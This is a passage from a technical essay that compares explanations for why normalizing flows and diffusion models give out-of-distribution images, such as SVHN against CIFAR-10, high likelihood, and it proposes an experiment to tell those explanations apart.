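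They found heavy overlap in the Glow model trained only on sneakers, which gives some support to the first premise. But this finding concerns one coordinate of one model. Bomatter and colleagues' tests could also usually distinguish the latent codes of house numbers from those of CIFAR-10 images in a model whose likelihood failed badly.

There is very little evidence for the second premise. Kamoi and Kobayashi show no histogram for a model trained on MNIST and tested on clothes, where the likelihood separates the two datasets. The closest evidence is from Jiang and colleagues, who trained a Glow model on SVHN and found that batches of CIFAR-10 codes nearly always fitted the prior better than held-out SVHN codes did. Another Glow trained on SVHN separated the two datasets by likelihood with an AUROC of 0.991. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that out-of-distribution codes can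 fit the prior without causing the likelihood to fail.

On the third premise, the bimodal prior changed both the histogram and the likelihood. But it also introduced class labels and a very large distance between the peaks, and the likelihood depends directly on the plotted coordinate. The experiment therefore shows that forcing codes apart can lower a likelihood, but not that overlap had raised it.

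### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the failure to the coupling layers. Each layer hides part of the image from its network, and training rewards large scales for that part because they increase the volume term. But large scales also push the code away from the origin, into regions where the prior is less dense, unless the shift has already brought the values close to zero. The layer therefore does best if it predicts the hidden pixels, subtracts the prediction and magnifies the remaining error, and it can magnify a smaller error more.

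In RealNVP, many layers hide pixels in a chessboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. A network trained on clothes can learn that a pixel surrounded by black is probably black, which is also true of digits. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the predictions inside a RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST and found them accurate for both clothes and digits. The scales were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour, which are common in simple images.

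As a rough calculation, suppose a simplified flow makes one prediction per pixel value, its errors are half as large for house numbers as for CIFAR-10 photographs, and it doubles the scale it applies to those errors. Each entry of a house number's code then has the same spread as a photograph's but adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the volume term. Over 3,072 entries this comes to about 2,130 nats, close to the 2,290-nat lead in Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow. The two datasets would have identical histograms in every coordinate, yet the overlap would contribute nothing to the lead. If the flow kept the scale the same instead, the house numbers' histograms would be half as wide, and the overlap would still be 0.68.

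Layers can also pass information to one another. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP on images of clothes, with layers that alternately predict the bottom half of an image from the top and the top from the bottom. The first layer predicted badly, but the next two reproduced the missing half almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothes cannot predict half of a 7 from the other half, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half for the next layer to use.

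To block both shortcuts, they narrowed the networks inside the layers. Two added layers squeeze the network's internal signal to a few numbers and expand it again, which leaves too little capacity to copy pixels. The prior remained a standard Gaussian. With 100 numbers, a RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST ranked clothes above digits, and with 50 or 10 the separation was clearer. With 10, some predictions for digits looked like clothes. The change helped less on CelebA, where SVHN still had slightly higher likelihood than the faces.

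This is strong evidence that a one-peaked prior does not make the failure inevitable, even with all ten classes of clothing. In another experiment that supports this conclusion, they trained ordinary RealNVP models to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the models separated the two clearly. However, this training did not generalize to other datasets. A flow trained to reject CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

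Models without coupling layers fail too, which is the main difficulty for this explanation. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.064 for the likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, against 0.063 for a flow. One could answer that diffusion models and PixelCNN also exploit neighbouring pixels, by other means.

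*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* reports an experiment that answer does not cover. It used independent component analysis to turn each image into a list of roughly independent features, which do not have neighbours in the way that pixels do. A RealNVP with fully connected networks, trained on 1,024 of these features, still had an AUROC of 0.23 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.08 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Prediction from neighbours may well cause much of the failure in ordinary flows, but it cannot be the only cause.

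### Typical sets and errors in the density

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed instead that images of house numbers lie in a dense region outside the model's typical set. If the same is true of their latent codes, those codes would be slightly closer to the origin than the training codes and would again overlap heavily with them in any single coordinate.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject overlap as an explanation for the failure. They argue that if even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 gave house numbers high density, the two datasets would have to share some support, meaning inputs to which both distributions give positive density. No detector could then separate the datasets perfectly, and a wrong model could detect out-of-distribution inputs better than the right one.

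To demonstrate the second consequence, they treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and trained another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The copy fitted those samples worse than the original did (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but was better at detecting celebrity faces as out-of-distribution (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. Among long sequences in which each entry is 1 with probability 75%, the sequence of all ones is the most probable, but it is not typical. Replacing one typical sequence with it gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so neither size nor probability is a reason to prefer the typical set.

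Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find it more plausible that the supports are disjoint, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with unlimited samples. They admit that this is untestable. If the supports are disjoint, the correct density of a house number is zero, and the high likelihood the model assigns to it is an error in the fitted model.

A tiny error in a model can make it rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to a million familiar images, and the model spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over 10,000 unfamiliar ones. Each familiar image then has probability 0.99 in a million and each unfamiliar one has 1 in a million, but the average log-likelihood of the familiar images has fallen by only 0.01 nats.

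The same reasoning applies to real images. If house numbers occupied a region 0.45 times as wide as that of CIFAR-10 in each of 3,072 directions, the region's volume would be e²⁴⁵³ times smaller. A model could then assign house numbers a log-density 2,290 nats higher than CIFAR-10 images and still generate a house number only about once in 10⁷⁰ draws.

Kamkari and colleagues reply that their models also gave OOD images higher likelihood than images the models had generated themselves. A model by definition fits its own samples perfectly, so poor fit cannot explain that ranking. But according to the error account, the mistake is giving the OOD images any density at all. The reply is therefore evidence only against the cruder claim that these models fit their training data badly.

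 The reply therefore tells only against the cruder claim that these models fit their training data badly.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also reports that among RealNVP models of various sizes trained on CelebA, those that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. This counts somewhat against the error account, but held-out likelihood is barely affected by errors in regions that contain no held-out images.

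A further objection is that a perfect model could fail as well. Let P be the in-distribution data, Q the OOD data and M the model, and let H be the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Then

mean log M(in-distribution) − mean log M(OOD) = KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P).

If M equals P, the OOD images score higher whenever H(P) − H(Q) exceeds KL(Q ‖ P). In the earlier example of 784 coordinates with variance 0.5 instead of 1, the entropies differ by 272 nats and the divergence is 76 nats, which gives the OOD images their lead of 196 nats. The failure occurs in one direction because only the less spread-out dataset can meet this condition.

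Kim reversed the usual likelihood ranking without retraining the flow, by perturbing inputs more strongly the less they resembled stored training images. The method worked even when the flow received only noise in place of the image. Likelihood clearly responds to entropy, but in this method the comparison with stored images identifies the unfamiliar inputs.

The answer again depends on the support of P. If P gives house numbers zero density, KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite and a perfect model cannot fail. The two sides largely agree about what trained models do but disagree about what a perfect model would do. A latent histogram comes from a trained model, so it cannot show which side is right.

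### Thin regions with high density

Kamkari and colleagues explain how a region can have high density but contain almost no probability. Their central quantity is local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions one can move from a point without leaving the dense region.

In their three-dimensional example, the model is a mixture of two Gaussians. The familiar one is wide in two directions and thin in the third, like a sheet. The unfamiliar one is wide in only one direction, like a thread. If the wide directions have standard deviation 1, the thin ones 0.0001, and the thread holds 0.1% of the probability, the density at the thread's centre is about ten times that at the sheet's, even though only one sample in a thousand would come from the thread.

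This explanation fits the one-way pattern, because only simpler data can form the thread. But it doesn't explain why a model trained on clothes places a thread exactly where digits lie. For that, Kamkari and colleagues cite the coupling-layer work, and they call the two explanations complementary.

For a flow, the estimated dimension is the number of singular values of the decoding map that exceed a threshold set with training data. These values measure how far the image moves when the code moves in different directions. The volume term is minus the sum of their logarithms, so an image with many tiny singular values has both a low estimated dimension and a large volume term. This can happen wherever the code lies, so the explanation makes no prediction about overlap.

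Their detector flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low.

| Model | Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| Flow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| Flow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| Flow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.944 |

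These AUROCs show that dimension provides information that likelihood lacks. They are weaker evidence about why likelihood fails, because correcting for how well an image compresses also raised the AUROC for digits to 0.939. The constant-volume Glow is harder to explain, because its volume term cannot have caused the wrong ranking.

### Learned features instead of pixels

The failure may come from modelling pixels. Two studies tested this by passing images through an encoder trained for another purpose and fitting a diffusion model to the resulting feature vectors. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) reports the usual wrong ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN with pixels, but the right one with features from ResNet-18, an image classifier. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution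 Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.933 for the same pair with ResNet-18 features.

Järve and colleagues also scored images by the prior density of the final code, without the volume term. This did slightly better, at 0.939. With suitable inputs, a code's position under a one-peaked prior can be a good indicator of whether an image is familiar.

That result is hard to reconcile with topology mismatch as the main cause. A classifier's features group images by class, so they should form more distinct clusters than pixels do and fit a one-peaked prior less well, yet detection improved. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar improvement with RealNVP, whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.06 on pixels to 0.73 on features from an ImageNet classifier. The smaller input is unlikely to fully explain that improvement, because the features have 1,792 entries,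 more than half the number of pixel values.

The choice of features matters greatly. Ding and colleagues used ImageNet as the familiar dataset and iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, as the unfamiliar one. The AUROC was 0.414 with the encoder MAE and 0.867 with the encoder DINO. Both encoders have the same architecture and training images, and both produce 768 features. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image, whereas DINO learns to give similar features to different views of an image. One pair of encoders is weak evidence for connecting MAE's failure with the coupling layers, which also learn by filling in what is hidden.

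The best support for the error account also comes from experiments on features. Using features from a third encoder, DINOv2, Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models that fit better also detected OOD images better. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on similar datasets. Its AUROC was 0.522, little better than guessing, while a simple Gaussian reached 0.709 on the same features, so they suspect that the diffusion model was poorly trained or too small.

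The strongest reply to the case for features is that an encoder discards information, and a density model cannot detect a difference that the encoder has removed. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, trained separate diffusion models on the features of three encoders, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset. These are the AUROCs with normalised features:

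| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

No single encoder is best at everything, so Bhuyan flags an image if its features from any one of the encoders are unusual enough. This gave at least 0.94 on every benchmark. The result shows that density models with a one-peaked prior can work, but it doesn't show which property of pixels makes them fail, because switching from pixels to features changes several things at once, including the number of entries, their correlations and what the encoder learned in its own training.

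### An experiment that could decide

The explanations differ a good deal in substance and hardly at all in what they predict for a latent histogram.

| Proposed cause | Expected histogram of one coordinate | Result that is hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| One-peaked prior | Heavy overlap | Narrower networks reverse the ranking under the same prior |
| Prediction from neighbours | Heavy overlap, OOD codes perhaps narrower | A flow trained on independent components also fails |
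| Typical set | Heavy overlap, OOD codes slightly narrower | House-number codes had typical lengths in Osada and colleagues' Glow |
| Errors in the density | Any, including heavy overlap | Better-fitting flows on pixels are not reliably better detectors |
| Thin regions | Any, including heavy overlap | The constant-volume Glow also fails |

To choose between them, one would have to vary the prior, the architecture and the labels separately. A manageable version would train flows on trousers and sneakers with either ordinary or narrowed networks, and combine each with four arrangements of the prior:

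- one peak
- two peaks, with no labels during training
- two peaks, with one kind of clothing assigned to each
- two peaks, with darker images assigned to one and brighter images to the other

Splitting the images by brightness gives the flow a pattern it can learn that is unrelated to the type of clothing. Random labels would force it to map near-identical sneakers to different peaks, and a bad fit could then obscure the result. The peaks should be only about 10 units apart, so that a digit halfway between them would lose 12.5 nats of log prior density, too little to produce a change of a thousand nats by itself.

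For each of the eight combinations, one would train several models, record the likelihoods of held-out clothes and digits, split into prior density and volume term, and measure overlap both in single coordinates, chosen by the same rule throughout, and in the whole code. If a classifier is trained to tell the two sets of codes apart and both sets are equally common, twice its error rate on new codes is an upper limit on joint overlap. The true joint overlap cannot change in a flow, so a measure that depends on distance would also be useful, such as how often a digit's nearest neighbour in latent space is an item of clothing. Repeating the experiment with VAEs would show what happens when joint overlap can vary.

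If topology mismatch matters, a prior with two peaks should lower the digits' likelihood even without labels. If the labels matter, the result should depend on how they divide the images. If the coupling layers matter most, the narrowed flows should assign clothes a higher likelihood than digits under every prior.

A flow with both narrowed networks and one peak would be the most informative about overlap, and Kirichenko and colleagues have already shown that such a flow can rank clothes above digits. If the digits' codes in this flow have moved away from those of the clothes, overlap remains a possible cause of the ordinary flow's failure. If the codes still overlap as much as in an ordinary flow, overlap cannot be the cause.
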